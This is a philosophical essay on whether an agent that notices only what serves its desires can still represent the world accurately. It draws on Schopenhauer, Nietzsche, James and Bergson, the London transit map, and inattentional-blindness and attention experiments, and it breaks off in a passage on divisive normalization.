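# Selective attention and objectivity: whether an agent that notices only what serves its desires can represent the world accurately

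## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

Selective attention means selecting some of the available information for further processing and leaving the rest. People and animals do this constantly, and what they select depends a good deal on what they want. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether an agent that notices only what serves its desires ends up with a false picture of the world or merely an incomplete one. The same issue arises for AI systems, since training rewards them for some things and not for others.

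A forager walks through a forest every morning, looking for ripe figs and watching for snakes. She does not notice the mosses or most of the birds. By noon she believes that the two trees by the stream have ripe fruit, that a snake lives under the fallen trunk, and that the path over the ridge is clear. She is right about all three. A botanist would find almost everything missing from her picture of the forest, but it is hard to find anything wrong in it. Now suppose she also believes that no birds nest by the stream, because she has never noticed a nest there, when in fact several do. This belief is false, and it came from the same habit of noticing. What separates it from the mere omissions in her picture?

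An animal need not make the mistake about the nests. In *Rats distinguish between absence of events and lack of evidence in contingency learning* (Waldmann, Schmid and colleagues, 2012), rats learned that a light consistently signaled sucrose, and were then shown the light without any sucrose. In some conditions a metal plate then blocked the drinking receptacle, so the rats could not check it. In others they could reach it and find nothing. In a later test, the rats that had faced the plate expected sucrose clearly more than the others did. They had apparently distinguished being unable to check from checking and finding nothing. But the rats could see the plate, whereas a forager whose eyes pass over a nest gets no comparable sign that she has missed something, so her case is harder.

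### The basic terms

A representation is a state or statement that presents the world as being a certain way, and so can be accurate or inaccurate. The forager's belief about the snake and her report of it back at camp are both representations. Desire covers more than conscious wishes. In *How is wishful seeing like wishful thinking?*, the philosopher Susanna Siegel groups it with preferences, motives, needs and goals. This broad use suits the forager, whose hunger directs her eyes whether or not she has formed a plan.

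Theorists disagree about why attention is selective. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Attention* describes some theories that attribute the selectivity to limits on what the brain can process, or on how many trains of thought a person can consciously entertain, and others that attribute it to the need to keep up a single coherent course of action. A large enough mind could avoid the problem by attending to everything if limited capacity were the whole explanation, but not if coherent action requires selection.

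Partiality here means leaving out some of the facts, not favoritism. Falsity means representing something as so when it is not. Every representation of any size is partial, so partiality alone is not much of an objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* cites Philip Kitcher's point that a great many truths interest nobody, such as the total number of offside positions in a low-level football competition. The objection has to be that the missing facts matter to some question. A set of truths is complete for a question if adding the remaining relevant truths would not change the answer. The forager's picture may be complete for the question of where to eat today but badly incomplete for the question of which birds live by the stream.

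*A Theory of Partial Truth for Scientific Statements* (2026) makes a similar formal distinction between quasi-truth, an older notion that allows for information that is still incomplete, and a graded measure of how adequately a proposition represents the facts. The graded measure concerns how well a claim fits the evidence already in hand.

Many beliefs also come in degrees, and we judge these by their calibration, meaning how closely the stated probabilities match how often the predictions turn out true. If the forager gives each of a hundred trees a 70 percent chance of bearing ripe fruit, about seventy of them should bear it. Someone can be well calibrated and still know very little. If three in ten trees bear fruit, a person who gives every tree a 30 percent chance is perfectly calibrated but can't tell the forager which trees to visit.

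### Three senses of objectivity

People mean different things when they call judges, measurements, newspapers and theories objective. Sometimes they mean faithfulness to facts, so that a representation is objective to the extent that it is right about how things are, whoever is looking. Sometimes they mean impartiality between interests, as people want from a referee. Sometimes they mean soundness of procedure, as when a laboratory follows a standard protocol so that nobody's preferences can affect the reading. In *Values and Objectivity*, Inkeri Koskinen includes impartiality and standardized process among the many meanings in use, and notes that people ascribe objectivity to individuals, processes, results and whole scientific communities.

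A representation can be objective in one of these senses and not in another. A defense lawyer is partial but may state only facts. A well-run opinion poll can produce the wrong figure because of an unlucky sample. The forager's picture takes only her own interests into account, and she followed no real procedure in forming it, but neither failing shows that any of it is false. The main subject here is faithfulness to facts, because the question is whether selective attention makes a representation false.

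This choice needs defending because, according to Koskinen, philosophers of science have almost unanimously rejected faithfulness to facts as an account of scientific objectivity. Much of the criticism concerns a stronger idea that often comes with it, a description of the world that does not depend on any perspective, which Thomas Nagel called the "view from nowhere". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thomas Kuhn argued that what scientists observe depends on the theories they bring with them, which makes it hard to establish which of two rival theories is more faithful to the facts. The question about selective attention does not require a view from nowhere. A tree's height does not depend on where the person measuring it stands or whether she wants to climb it, and she can measure it correctly from where she is. Kuhn's worry would apply if desire also shaped the concepts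 she measures with, but that claim needs a separate argument.

### The transit map

A transit map is a good test case because it is selective by design and many people rely on it. In *Mind the Map!*, Zhan Guo (2010) tells the history of the London Underground diagram, which Harry Beck sketched in 1931 and the Underground adopted in 1933. Beck ran every line vertically, horizontally or at 45 degrees, enlarged the center, and left out everything on the surface except the Thames. The map is partial because it omits the streets. It would be false if it put Green Park station on the Bakerloo line, because passengers read the colored lines as showing which trains stop where, and Bakerloo trains do not stop at Green Park.

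Distances are less straightforward. In a test Guo reports, the map captured only about four percent of the variation in the actual spatial relationships. The map shows Notting Hill Gate west of Paddington, but it is actually to the south. This is an error if the map is presented as showing directions and distances to scale, and otherwise it is a drawing convention. New York's transit authority took the second view when people complained of mistakes in its own map. "This is not a street map. This is a subway map," its spokesman said, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Transit Users Trust Distorted Subway Maps Way Too Much*.

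So whether a representation is false depends on what it is meant to show. Elisabeth Camp (2018) makes the related point in *Why Maps are Not Propositional* that people can plausibly judge a map true or false, but typically only relative to certain purposes, and often for only part of what it represents.

The spokesman's defense is open to abuse, since anyone who has drawn a bad map could say afterward that it was never meant to show what it got wrong. What a map purports to show has to rest on conventions that its makers and readers share, and readers may not follow them. Ilya Birman, in *Map and reality*, thinks they do, because readers who see that the stations are all the same distance apart will recognize the spacing as a convention and not rely on it.

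Guo's evidence, however, shows that a diagram can get every connection right and still lead people onto slower routes. He took 18,894 trips from passenger surveys, identified the alternative routes for each, and estimated how a route's length on the map and its actual travel time affected passengers' choices. Passengers were 0.416 percent less likely to take a route if it looked 10 percent longer on the map, and 0.194 percent less likely if it really took 10 percent longer. Both effects are small, but the map's was about twice as large, and it was still 1.69 times as large among people who rode at least five days a week. Guo concludes that passengers often trust the map more than their own experience. That may not be quite right, because his measure of map distance also reflects the turns and connections on a route. Some passengers may have preferred the route that looked tidier without believing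 anything about its length, though the map would still have influenced their choice.

Blank space on a map raises a similar problem. Futility Closet's *Maps and Symbols* (2022) relays an example from the philosopher Ben Bronner, in which a map marks the mountains north of a river but not those south of it. People tend to call that map inaccurate. Yet they see a map that marks only some national capitals as incomplete, and the sentence "there are mountains north of the river" is true whatever lies to the south. Bronner thinks people who call the first map inaccurate confuse what it conveys with what it literally represents. If he is right, the blank space is not false, though it can still mislead anyone who takes blank to mean empty.

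Nothing in the forager's picture of the forest explains how to read it, and only she uses it, so what it represents must depend on how she uses it. If she steps without looking wherever she has noticed no snake, she is treating "no snake noticed" as "no snake", and her picture is false wherever there is a snake she hasn't noticed. If she treads carefully in places she hasn't checked, her picture is incomplete there but not false.

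### Where desire selects

Desire can affect what gets into a representation, and what gets passed on, at four points:

1. Which questions the agent asks. The forager wonders where the figs are ripe and never how many kinds of moss there are.
2. Which evidence it gathers. She walks the stream bank, where figs grow, more often than the dry slope.
3. Which facts it notices and keeps. On the bank she sees the fruit and not the nest above it, and by evening she has forgotten the trees that were bare.
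4. Which facts it reports. At camp she describes one good tree and keeps the better one to herself.

An agent's selection rule is whatever determines, consciously or not, which facts it notices, gathers or reports. In probability theory, that rule affects what the facts are evidence for.

Max Weber drew up a comparable list for science in 1917. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his stages are choosing a research problem, gathering evidence, accepting a hypothesis, and spreading and applying the results. Most philosophers of science regard the role of values as contentious only in gathering evidence and accepting hypotheses. Almost everyone accepts that interests influence which problems scientists choose. Acceptance has no counterpart among the four points above, because a desire that influences it affects the conclusion a scientist draws, not the selection of facts.

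In the narrow sense, wishful thinking occurs when a desire changes the conclusion someone draws from the evidence she has. Siegel uses the term more widely, to cover two modes. In the "responsive" mode, the only one that fits the narrow sense, desires control what a person believes in response to her evidence. In the "selective" mode, desires determine which evidence she has in the first place.

In *Real Self-Deception*, Alfred Mele (1998) describes one person whose desire affects how he interprets evidence and another whose desire affects what she attends to. Sid wants Roz to love him. When she refuses to date him and reminds him that she has a steady boyfriend, he concludes that she is playing hard to get, so he takes evidence that she isn't interested as evidence that she is. Ann has evidence that her husband is having an affair, but she tells herself that considering it would be a waste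 of time, and so she doesn't.

Real cases are often hard to classify as selection or wishful thinking. Mele discusses an experiment by psychologist Ziva Kunda in which 75 women and 86 men read an article alleging that caffeine put women at risk of fibrocystic disease, which the article associated with breast cancer. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were significantly less convinced than women who consumed little. Among the men, the difference was much smaller and in the opposite direction. Mele suggests that the women under threat may have read the article hypercritically, looking for reasons to doubt it, or may have read it less carefully. Careless reading is selection, while hypercritical reading is closer to wishful thinking, although looking for reasons to doubt is also a way of gathering evidence.

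A further dispute concerns people whose desires affect only which evidence they notice. Suppose someone unknowingly screens out all the evidence against a belief but responds properly to the evidence she still has. Siegel reports that Thomas Kelly thinks such a belief could be well-founded and that Hilary Kornblith suggests the opposite. They disagree about whether the belief is reasonable, which is a separate question from whether it is true, since a reasonable person can be wrong.

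### Two simple answers

One simple answer to the question about the forager is that selection always distorts. A picture shaped by the forager's desires reflects the forager as much as the forest, so it cannot be faithful to the forest. The opposite answer is that selection never distorts, because leaving out a truth adds no falsehood and the remaining facts are still true.

One of Siegel's cases counts against the view that selection by desire always leads to error. Someone wants to see Jack cross the finish line, so she stands where she can see well, and she sees him cross it. Her desire selected what she saw, and she saw it correctly. Another case, from *Can Selection Effects on Experience Influence its Rational Role?*, counts against the opposite view. Siegel imagines a person searching a crowded picture against the clock. She looks for the sad faces and then for the happy ones, and each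 time the experimenter tells her that she found them all. Next she must find the red things. Without her knowing it, a hope that red things are square directs her attention, so she sees the red squares correctly but misses every other red shape. She wrongly concludes that all the red things in the picture are square.

A defender of "never" can reply that the selection did no harm by itself, and that the falsehood came in with the step from "all the red things I found" to "all the red things there are". The falsehood did enter there. But the experimenter had told the searcher that her first two searches were complete, and she could not have learned from anything she saw during the third that it was different. It would be odd to explain her mistake without mentioning the hope that guided where she looked.

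## Does knowledge in the service of desire falsify? Schopenhauer, Nietzsche, James and Bergson

The view that selection by desire always distorts had a serious defender in the German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer (1788–1860). He argued for it in *The World as Will and Idea* (English edition, 1909), mostly in chapters he added in 1844. His word "will" covers far more than deliberate choice. Charles Boddicker (2021), in *Knowledge (Erkenntniss) and Affect in Nietzsche*, quotes a list in which Schopenhauer counts longing, hope, fear, hatred and mourning as forms of willing. His argument has four steps:

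1. The intellect is a tool of the will. People have it for the same reason that they have hands and teeth, which is to keep themselves and their species alive.
2. Such a tool presents things only in their relations, above all their relations to what the person wants.
3. Any excitement of the will falsifies the intellect's results.
4. So only a knower whose will is silent can know things objectively.

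Schopenhauer supported the claim about tools by comparing animals. He thought that each species has as much intellect as its way of life demands, and that human beings need a great deal because they have no claws and little muscle. He makes the claim about relations most plainly in a chapter called *On the Cognition of the Ideas* (2018 translation). We ordinarily think of a ship in terms of its use, and of other people in terms of what they are to us. We also study how things relate to each other, as scientists do. Schopenhauer regarded this as a step toward objectivity because it serves the will only indirectly, but it is still knowledge of relations.

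Schopenhauer relied on examples to support his claim that the will falsifies knowledge. Frightened people run straight into the flames of a burning building. People doing accounts make more mistakes in their own favor than against it, without meaning to cheat. Hope makes what we wish for seem likely, and fear does the same for what we dread. His remedy is a rare, brief state in which someone becomes so absorbed in a landscape or a building that he forgets himself and his desires. Schopenhauer calls a person in this state "the pure subject of knowing".

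### Two claims in one argument

The claim about relations concerns partiality. A captain who inspects a ship only to judge whether it will survive the crossing learns nothing about its carvings, but she may be right that the hull is sound. Similarly, figs are good for people to eat, and this is a fact about how figs relate to people. Schopenhauer could rank such knowledge low because he believed that things have an inner nature distinct from all their relations. Someone who rejects that metaphysics can call the captain's knowledge limited but has no reason to call it defective.

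The claim that excitement distorts knowledge needs separate support, because an intellect could present only relations and still present them accurately. An intellect that exists to keep an animal alive needs to get at least some of those relations right.

One of Schopenhauer's examples shows how easily the two claims are confused. Love and hate, he writes, "falsify our judgment entirely", and in our enemies "we see nothing but faults". Suppose Clara hates her neighbor. She notices that he is stingy, that he boasts and that he always arrives late, and she is right each time. She doesn't notice that he visits his sick brother every evening. Her picture of him is incomplete, and it becomes false if she concludes that he has no good qualities. It would also be false if she took his shyness for contempt, but then hatred would have changed how she interpreted something she did notice. Schopenhauer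 doesn't separate these cases. In the same sentence he adds that even the faults of people we love seem amiable to us, which is a matter of interpretation, since a lover who finds a fault charming has noticed it.

So "entirely" is too strong. Someone who notices only her enemy's faults may be right about every one of them, though the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson has argued that a set of truths can still be biased.

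Schopenhauer has a stronger, less familiar example. Someone with a lot at stake lists all the ways a matter could turn out and believes the list is complete. Then something happens that was not on it, and Schopenhauer thinks this is almost always something unfavorable. In his image, the will had covered the worst case with its hand. Every outcome on the list was possible, so the error was thinking there were no others. Siegel's searcher made the same kind of mistake when she took the red squares she had found for all the red things in the picture. The person making the list had even tried to be thorough, but her wishes kept her from discovering that she had failed. However, Schopenhauer does not count such cases, and by his own account people remember best what touches their hopes and fears, so he may have remembered the unpleasant surprises and forgotten the others.

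Schopenhauer also collected examples in which desire improves knowledge. The dullest man becomes observant when his wishes are at stake. A hare lies still in a furrow while the hunter walks past. A miser never forgets a loss, and a horse stops at an inn where it ate long ago. Schopenhauer took both the good and the bad effects as evidence that the intellect is subordinate to the will, and perhaps they are. But they can't both support the conclusion that objectivity requires the will to be silent. That conclusion depends on desire regularly spoiling knowledge, and in these examples desire seems to help.

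Perhaps desire falsifies mainly where a false belief is pleasant to hold. A hopeful person gets some comfort from believing that things will go well, whether or not they do, and Schopenhauer himself compares hope to a nurse who quiets a child with stories. The hare, however, survives only if its behavior suits where the hunter actually is. Fear doesn't fit this suggestion well, since exaggerating a danger comforts nobody.

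Even if desire did more harm than this, silencing it would be an odd remedy for mistakes in keeping track of outcomes. Schopenhauer held that the will fixes a person's attention in abstract thought, and that a being with no will could hardly have a memory. His ideal knower therefore couldn't go back over past outcomes to check for mistakes. Boddicker explains that this would not have troubled Schopenhauer, because the knowledge he prized most is absorption in an object, without concepts or propositions. Such absorption may be worth having, but Clara couldn't learn from it whether her neighbor has any virtues. Schopenhauer's more modest advice, to keep a cool head in danger and in dealing with enemies, would help her more, and she could follow it while still wanting things.

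### Nietzsche's reply

Friedrich Nietzsche attacked this ideal in *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887), in section 12 of the third essay. Boddicker, who quotes the passage, argues that Schopenhauer is its main target. Nietzsche writes that to imagine a knower without a will is to imagine an eye that looks in no direction. Such an eye would lack the "active and interpretive forces" needed to see anything. He proposes a different kind of objectivity, the ability to control one's "pro and contra" and to shift them in and out. He holds that the more affects (his term for emotions and similar states) people let inform their view of a matter, the more complete their concept of it will be.

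According to Boddicker, Nietzsche claims that affects always guide inquiry, and he also recommends approaching a subject from several affective standpoints. One can accept the claim without the recommendation.

The comparison with the eye is a good argument against a knower who has no standpoint, but a weaker argument that desire must supply the standpoint. A night watchman can check the doors in the order printed on a list, however he feels about them. The comparison also gives no reason to expect error, because pointing an eye at one thing doesn't make it see that thing wrongly. If Nietzsche is right, all knowledge is partial, but it may still be true.

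Most simply, a concept could become "more complete" by taking in more truths. Clara's picture of her neighbor would improve in this way if she spent an afternoon seeing him as his brother does. Mark Alfano gives a more specific account in *Nietzsche's affective perspectivism as a philosophical methodology*. He thinks that by moving through a variety of emotions, a person can detect the full range of a thing's evaluative properties, including what deserves admiration and what deserves contempt. This is hard to reconcile with a passage Alfano quotes from *The Gay Science*, in which Nietzsche says that nature has no value except what people have given it. If people give things their value, it is unclear what a change of emotion could detect.

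Adding perspectives removes some errors, and it works well against the belief that there is nothing else to see. One visit to the brother would refute Clara's view that her neighbor has no good qualities. But adding perspectives can't remove a mistake that they all share, and it may introduce new ones. If the brother believes that the neighbor has no faults, Clara needs a way to decide which of them is wrong about what, and more perspectives won't necessarily provide one. Jessica Berry, whose reading Alfano reports, thinks that taking many perspectives leads people to suspend judgment, which would protect them from error but leave them with fewer beliefs.

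Paul Katsafanas, whom Boddicker quotes, raises a blunter objection. He imagines a juror in a murder trial who tries to feel rage, sympathy, a desire for revenge and a desire to forgive. He finds it incredible that this "emotional tangle" would help her weigh the evidence. Boddicker replies that Nietzsche was asking how to investigate a subject such as morality, not how to establish who murdered whom, and that changing one's affective standpoint helps with that because it changes what stands out.

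This reply is probably fair to Nietzsche, but it is a large concession. If having more affects doesn't help people find out who the murderer is, then what Nietzsche calls objectivity is not faithfulness to facts in general. Sympathy for the accused might still help the juror in a more modest way, by sending her back to an alibi she had overlooked. If she then checked the alibi, she could correct her view.

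Boddicker's examples concern moral feelings. Nietzsche criticized his contemporary Paul Rée for writing a history of morality while taking for granted that selflessness is good. In the *Genealogy*, Nietzsche tells a parable in which lambs call birds of prey evil, and the birds reply that they have nothing against lambs, which are delicious. A reader who can briefly enjoy the birds' point of view may discover an assumption she didn't know she was making. On Boddicker's account, affects are useful because they reveal where a person's judgments come from in this way. But sharing the birds' amusement doesn't establish Nietzsche's claim that morality grew out of resentment, which needs historical evidence.

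### Did Nietzsche think that perspectives falsify?

Nietzsche often wrote as if knowledge in the service of desire does falsify. In an 1873 essay, *On Truth and Lie in an Extra-Moral Sense*, he observed that insects and birds perceive a different world from ours, and called it meaningless to ask whose perception is more correct. He took this to support the view that truths are illusions. But if there is no correct way to perceive the world, neither the bird nor the human has perceived it incorrectly.

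Nietzsche goes further in section 354 of *The Gay Science*, the only passage in his published works where Alfano finds the word "perspectivism". He writes there that becoming conscious of anything involves "corruption, falsification, superficialization, and generalization". Like Schopenhauer, he groups partiality with distortion. But someone who thinks of a particular oak merely as a tree is being general and superficial without being wrong, because the oak is a tree.

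Maudemarie Clark argued in *Nietzsche on Truth and Philosophy* (1990) that Nietzsche eventually gave up the "falsification thesis", her name for the view that human knowledge necessarily distorts reality. According to *Nietzsche's Positivism* (2004), she thinks he does not commit himself to it in his last six books, beginning with the *Genealogy*. She explains the change by his rejection of Kant's idea of the thing in itself, a thing as it is apart from any way of knowing it. If things had a nature that humans could not know, all human knowledge could be false. Once Nietzsche rejected the idea of such a nature, there was nothing left for knowledge in general to distort.

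The dates are a problem for Clark's account, because Nietzsche wrote section 354 at around the same time as the *Genealogy*. In *Nietzsche on Falsification, Perspectivism and Artistry* (2017), Jeremy Page rejects her account and interprets the remarks about falsification alongside Nietzsche's views on perspective, artistry and honesty. Clark has since revised her interpretation in *Perspectivism and Falsification Revisited* (2018), where she restricts the kinds of knowledge to which perspectivism applies. Her philosophical point doesn't depend on the dates, though. If things have no nature beyond our reach, there is no general reason to call perspectival knowledge false, although people can still make ordinary errors, as Clara does.

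Brian Leiter (1994), in *Perspectivism in Nietzsche's Genealogy of Morals*, takes seriously Nietzsche's comparison of knowing to seeing. Justin Marquis, in *Contra Leiter's Anti-Skeptical Interpretation of Nietzsche's Perspectivism*, lists the four claims about sight that Leiter relies on. People always see an object from some angle and distance, and under some conditions. The more angles they see it from, the better they know what it is like. They never run out of new angles. And they can identify conditions that spoil the view, such as being too far away. None of this suggests that seeing from an angle means seeing falsely. By analogy, a person's interests determine which features of a thing she sees, but not what those features are like.

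In *Knowledge and Affect* (2017), Leiter gives the Greek historian Thucydides as a model of Nietzschean objectivity, since he could suspend moral judgment to understand how people really behaved. The example is sensible, but it depends on switching off an affect, which brings Nietzsche closer to Schopenhauer than the advice to use more affects in looking at a matter would suggest.

Alfano reports Ken Gemes's point that the role Leiter gives to interests can sound trivial, since people naturally look into what they care about and so know more about it. Alfano thinks Leiter would need more argument to support the stronger claim that interests or affects partly make up a person's knowledge. But the modest claim is enough to answer someone who thinks that interested knowledge must be false. If caring about figs only leads a forager to learn more about them, it doesn't make her knowledge of figs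 less accurate.

Marquis attacks the analogy. He imagines a hologram of a chair that is convincing down to the microscopic level. Someone who looks at it from more and more angles builds an ever more detailed conception of a chair that isn't there. More perspectives therefore help only when nothing is distorting them all. Leiter would answer that people can identify distorting conditions. Marquis agrees that they can identify many, but not that they could ever be sure of having identified them all. A person examining a diamond with a magnifying glass sees its flaws better than someone glancing at it from across the room, but both might suffer from a distortion that neither can detect.

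This shows that Leiter's analogy cannot refute a determined skeptic. But undetectable distortion would threaten any knower, even one without desires, so it gives no special reason to distrust knowledge that serves desire. Marquis's other argument is more relevant. He reads Nietzsche as holding that instincts secretly guide thought, so that people can't tell whether they accept a judgment because of the evidence or because of their instincts. If so, their judgments could still be right, but only by accident, and so wouldn't be knowledge in the usual sense.

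Leiter's analogy has a more everyday weakness. Someone looking at the front of a house knows it has a back and roughly how to get there, but Clara, like the forager who overlooks a nest, gets no sign that she is missing anything.

Nietzsche may not have been writing about knowledge in this passage at all. Boddicker reports that Gemes reads it as being about health. On this reading, people fall ill when they repress their drives, and Nietzsche wants them to express as many drives as possible. Alfano's study of Nietzsche's vocabulary gives this some support. In the published works, words for perspective occur more often with the concept of life than with any other central concept he tracked, 23 times against 12 for conscience and 11 for value. Boddicker accepts that health matters most to Nietzsche in the passage, but objects that Nietzsche addresses his readers there "particularly as knowers",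 and that seeking knowledge can itself be a healthy way to express one's drives. If Gemes is right, the passage is not evidence for or against the claim that desire falsifies knowledge.

Other readers worry that perspectivism refutes itself. Boddicker discusses the version of this objection that Lanier Anderson tries to answer. If all knowledge belongs to some partial perspective, then so does perspectivism, and people with other perspectives seem to have no reason to accept it. But this is a problem only if coming from a perspective counts against a claim. Hatred may have led Clara to notice that her neighbor is stingy, but he is still stingy, even from his brother's point of view.

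### James on purpose and concepts

The American philosopher and psychologist William James shared Schopenhauer's view that thinking serves practical ends, but drew a milder conclusion. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), he argues that people think in order to act, and that because they can do only one thing at a time, they consider only one aspect of a thing at a time. While he is writing, he thinks of his paper as something to write on. If he needed a fire and had nothing else to burn, he would think of it as fuel. The paper is also thin, American, and a certain distance from a stone in his neighbor's field. None of these properties is absolutely essential to it. People call a property the essence of a thing when it matters so much to their interests that they can neglect the rest.

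It doesn't follow that any of these descriptions is false. In another of James's examples, water is as truly something that quenches thirst as it is H₂O. Chemists prefer the formula because it is more useful for their purposes. James admits that he is always unjust to the aspects he ignores, but the injustice is that he leaves them out. He could therefore agree with Schopenhauer about what the intellect is for without thinking that it falsifies.

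James also describes four men who tour Europe. One comes home with impressions of costumes, buildings and paintings. Another remembers prices, populations and drains, and a third remembers the theaters and restaurants. The fourth was so absorbed in his own thoughts that he can name only a few of the places he passed through. All four accounts may be true. But suppose a friend asks the second man whether Vienna has good theaters, and he says it has none because he can't recall any. He should have said he didn't know. James doesn't explain why, though he explains well why the man can't recall any theaters.

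James comes closer to an account of error when he discusses reasoning. A person who reasons, he says, picks out one property of a thing and lets it stand for the whole. This works as long as the neglected properties make no difference to the conclusion. Suppose James thinks of his paper as fuel and expects it to light, but it is soaking wet. He was right that paper burns, but his prediction is false because he neglected the wetness. His interest in a fire gave him good reason to check whether the paper was wet, but he also needed to know something about wet paper to realize that wetness mattered. James's theory explains why a purpose makes some properties worth selecting, but it doesn't explain how people know when they have selected enough.

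### Bergson on perception as subtraction

The French philosopher Henri Bergson held a similar view of perception itself. In *Matter and Memory* (1896), he explains perception by what the mind takes away from the physical world, whereas many theories explain it by what the mind adds. He calls material things "images" because he thinks they exist independently of us and yet are much as they appear. Each of them acts on all the others, but a living body responds to only some of these influences. Those that make no difference to what it might do pass through it. The creature perceives those it could act on, which stand out somewhat as light does when a surface reflects it. Its perception contains less than the object does, but nothing foreign to the object. A mere point of matter, which registers influences from everywhere, would in a sense perceive far more than any animal, but it would pick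 nothing out.

If perception only subtracts, perceivers can miss things but can't misperceive them. People do misperceive things, and Bergson thinks these illusions come from memory. Perception without memory, which he calls "pure perception", exists only in theory. In practice, memories mix with what people perceive and often replace it. A fast reader takes in a few features of each word and supplies the rest from memory, which sometimes makes her read a word that isn't on the page.

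But the reader had to add something because she had taken in so little. Subtraction leaves gaps, which people fill without noticing. Bergson thinks practical need also influences which memories return, favoring those that help with the action at hand. This usually gives the reader the right word, but he doesn't explain why it sometimes gives her the wrong one. A memory can help her get to the end of the sentence quickly and still not match the print.

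Bergson's claim that perception adds nothing to its object also depends on his unusual view of matter. If the color of a fig is partly a product of the eye and brain, perception adds something before memory plays any part. Bergson would face a similar problem if wanting the fig made it look larger or nearer, a possibility psychologists have tested in the laboratory.

Bergson's own account of matter raises a further difficulty. He thought that people artificially divide the world into separate bodies with sharp outlines because it helps them act. An animal that sees a stone picks it out by leaving aside the stone's connections with everything around it. Everything the animal sees belongs to the stone, but if it takes the stone to be a separate thing, it is mistaken by Bergson's own standards, and the mistake comes from leaving something out.

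## Whether attention and desire change how things look

Experiments suggest that attention both makes people miss things and changes how the things they notice look, and that hope affects what people say they see. If perception only subtracted from the world, as Bergson thought, attention could make people miss things but couldn't change how anything looked. These effects are easy to confuse. Suppose the forager reports a tree with three ripe figs. She may have missed a fourth. The three may have looked a deeper purple to her than if she had been watching for snakes. Or she may have hoped for ripe figs and called them ripe on thin evidence. Missing the fourth fig is partiality. Philosophers disagree about whether the deeper purple is falsity. It is also disputed whether hope changes what people see or only what they conclude and report.

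### Missing what is in plain view

Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice a clearly visible thing because one's attention is elsewhere. Simons and Chabris (1999), in *Gorillas in our midst*, tested it with 75-second films of two teams, one in white shirts and one in black, each passing a basketball. Observers counted one team's passes. About 45 seconds in, a woman carrying an open umbrella or a woman in a gorilla costume walked through the players for five seconds. Afterward the experimenters asked observers whether they had noticed anything unusual, then asked increasingly specific questions. Of the 192 observers whose answers they analyzed, 46 percent had missed the woman.

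Whether people noticed the event depended a good deal on their task. When they only had to count passes, 64 percent noticed it, compared with 45 percent when they had to count bounced and aerial passes separately. The gorilla was black, and 58 percent of those watching the black team noticed it, but only 27 percent of those watching the white team did. In another film the gorilla stopped among the players, faced the camera and thumped its chest. Six of the twelve people who watched it while counting the white team's passes didn't notice the gorilla.

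Someone who missed the gorilla may still have counted the passes correctly. Her picture of the film is incomplete, but it becomes false only if she concludes that nobody except the players crossed the floor. The forager makes the same kind of mistake about the nests.

Simons and Chabris think it unlikely that people saw the gorilla and forgot it at once, because of an earlier experiment by Robert Becklen and Daniel Cervone with a similar film. Viewers were no more likely to report the umbrella woman when the film stopped as soon as she had left (33 percent) than when it ran to the end (35 percent).

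People who fail to notice something may still see part of it. In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025) asked people which arm of a briefly shown cross was longer, and on the fourth trial added a red line to one side. Afterward, 28.6 percent said they had noticed nothing unusual. The experimenters then told participants there had been a line and asked which side it was on. Of those who said they had noticed nothing, 63.6 percent chose correctly, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Across five experiments with more than 25,000 people, those who denied noticing an object could, as a group, report some of its features. People were also reluctant to say they had noticed something. In the largest experiment, 29 percent of those shown an extra object denied noticing one, while only 7 percent of those shown nothing extra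 claimed to have noticed something.

The 63.6 percent doesn't show that everyone who said no had seen something, because about a quarter of them could have known the answer while the rest guessed. Nartker and colleagues prefer to treat awareness as a matter of degree, and they found that even people who were highly confident they had noticed nothing did better than chance as a group. If they are right, some people who seem to have missed the line were just cautious in what they reported. Someone who faintly saw the line but says she noticed nothing may be wrong about her own experience without saying anything false about the screen.

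### Looking stronger than it is

Researchers have long disagreed about whether attention also changes how things look to the people who notice them. William James and Hermann von Helmholtz thought that attention makes sensations more intense, but Gustav Fechner, one of the founders of experimental psychology, disagreed. In *Attention alters appearance*, Carrasco, Ling and Read (2004) found a way to test this without asking people to describe their sensations.

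In each main experiment, sixteen observers kept their eyes on a central point while two striped patches appeared for 40 milliseconds, one on each side. The patches could differ in contrast, the difference in brightness between the light and dark stripes. Each patch tilted left or right, and observers reported the tilt of whichever one looked higher in contrast. Just before the patches appeared, a small black dot flashed either at the center or above where one of them would appear. A dot above a patch's location drew attention there but gave no information about contrast or tilt, and the patches vanished before anyone could look toward them.

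When the dot was at the center, observers judged patches of equal contrast to be equal. When it was next to a patch, that patch looked higher in contrast. With the dot beside it, a patch of 16 percent contrast looked equal to a 22 percent patch without one, and a 22 percent patch looked equal to a 28 percent patch. Attention therefore made people worse at judging which patch had more contrast, but it improved their reports of the tilt by about 10 percent at the point where the two patches looked equal in contrast.

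The observers might simply have favored the side with the dot. To check this, Carrasco and colleagues left half a second between the dot and the patches, long enough for the involuntary pull on attention to fade, and the effect disappeared. They also asked some observers which patch looked *lower* in contrast. If these observers had a habit of choosing the side with the dot, they would still have chosen it, but they chose it less often.

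Prinzmetal, Long and Leonhardt replicated the effect, but it disappeared with higher-contrast patches, and a dot shown after the patches worked as well as one shown before. They think people who could barely see the patches guessed there had been something near the dot. This is a reasonable explanation for faint patches, but not for the results at 22 percent contrast. In *Transient Attention Does Change the Appearance* (2019), Zhang, Cai and Zhou told people whether to pick the higher or the lower contrast only after the patches had gone, so nobody could lean toward an answer in advance. With attention, a 22 percent patch still looked like one of about 27 percent, but a 60 percent patch looked like one of about 52 percent. Attention apparently makes strong contrasts look weaker as well as making weak ones look stronger.

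### Divisive normalization

The leading explanation of how attention could have such effects is divisive normalization, in which the brain divides each neuron's activity by the activity of a large group of neurons. Reynolds and Heeger (2009), in *The Normalization Model of Attention*, worked out a version for a whole population of visual neurons. For a single patch it goes roughly like this:

1. A visual neuron responds to certain patterns in a certain region of space, and higher contrast gives it a stronger input.
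2. Attention multiplies the input that comes from the attended place.
3. The circuit divides the result by the pooled activity of many neurons, including some that respond to other patterns and to neighboring places.
4. Later stages of processing receive only the result of the division.

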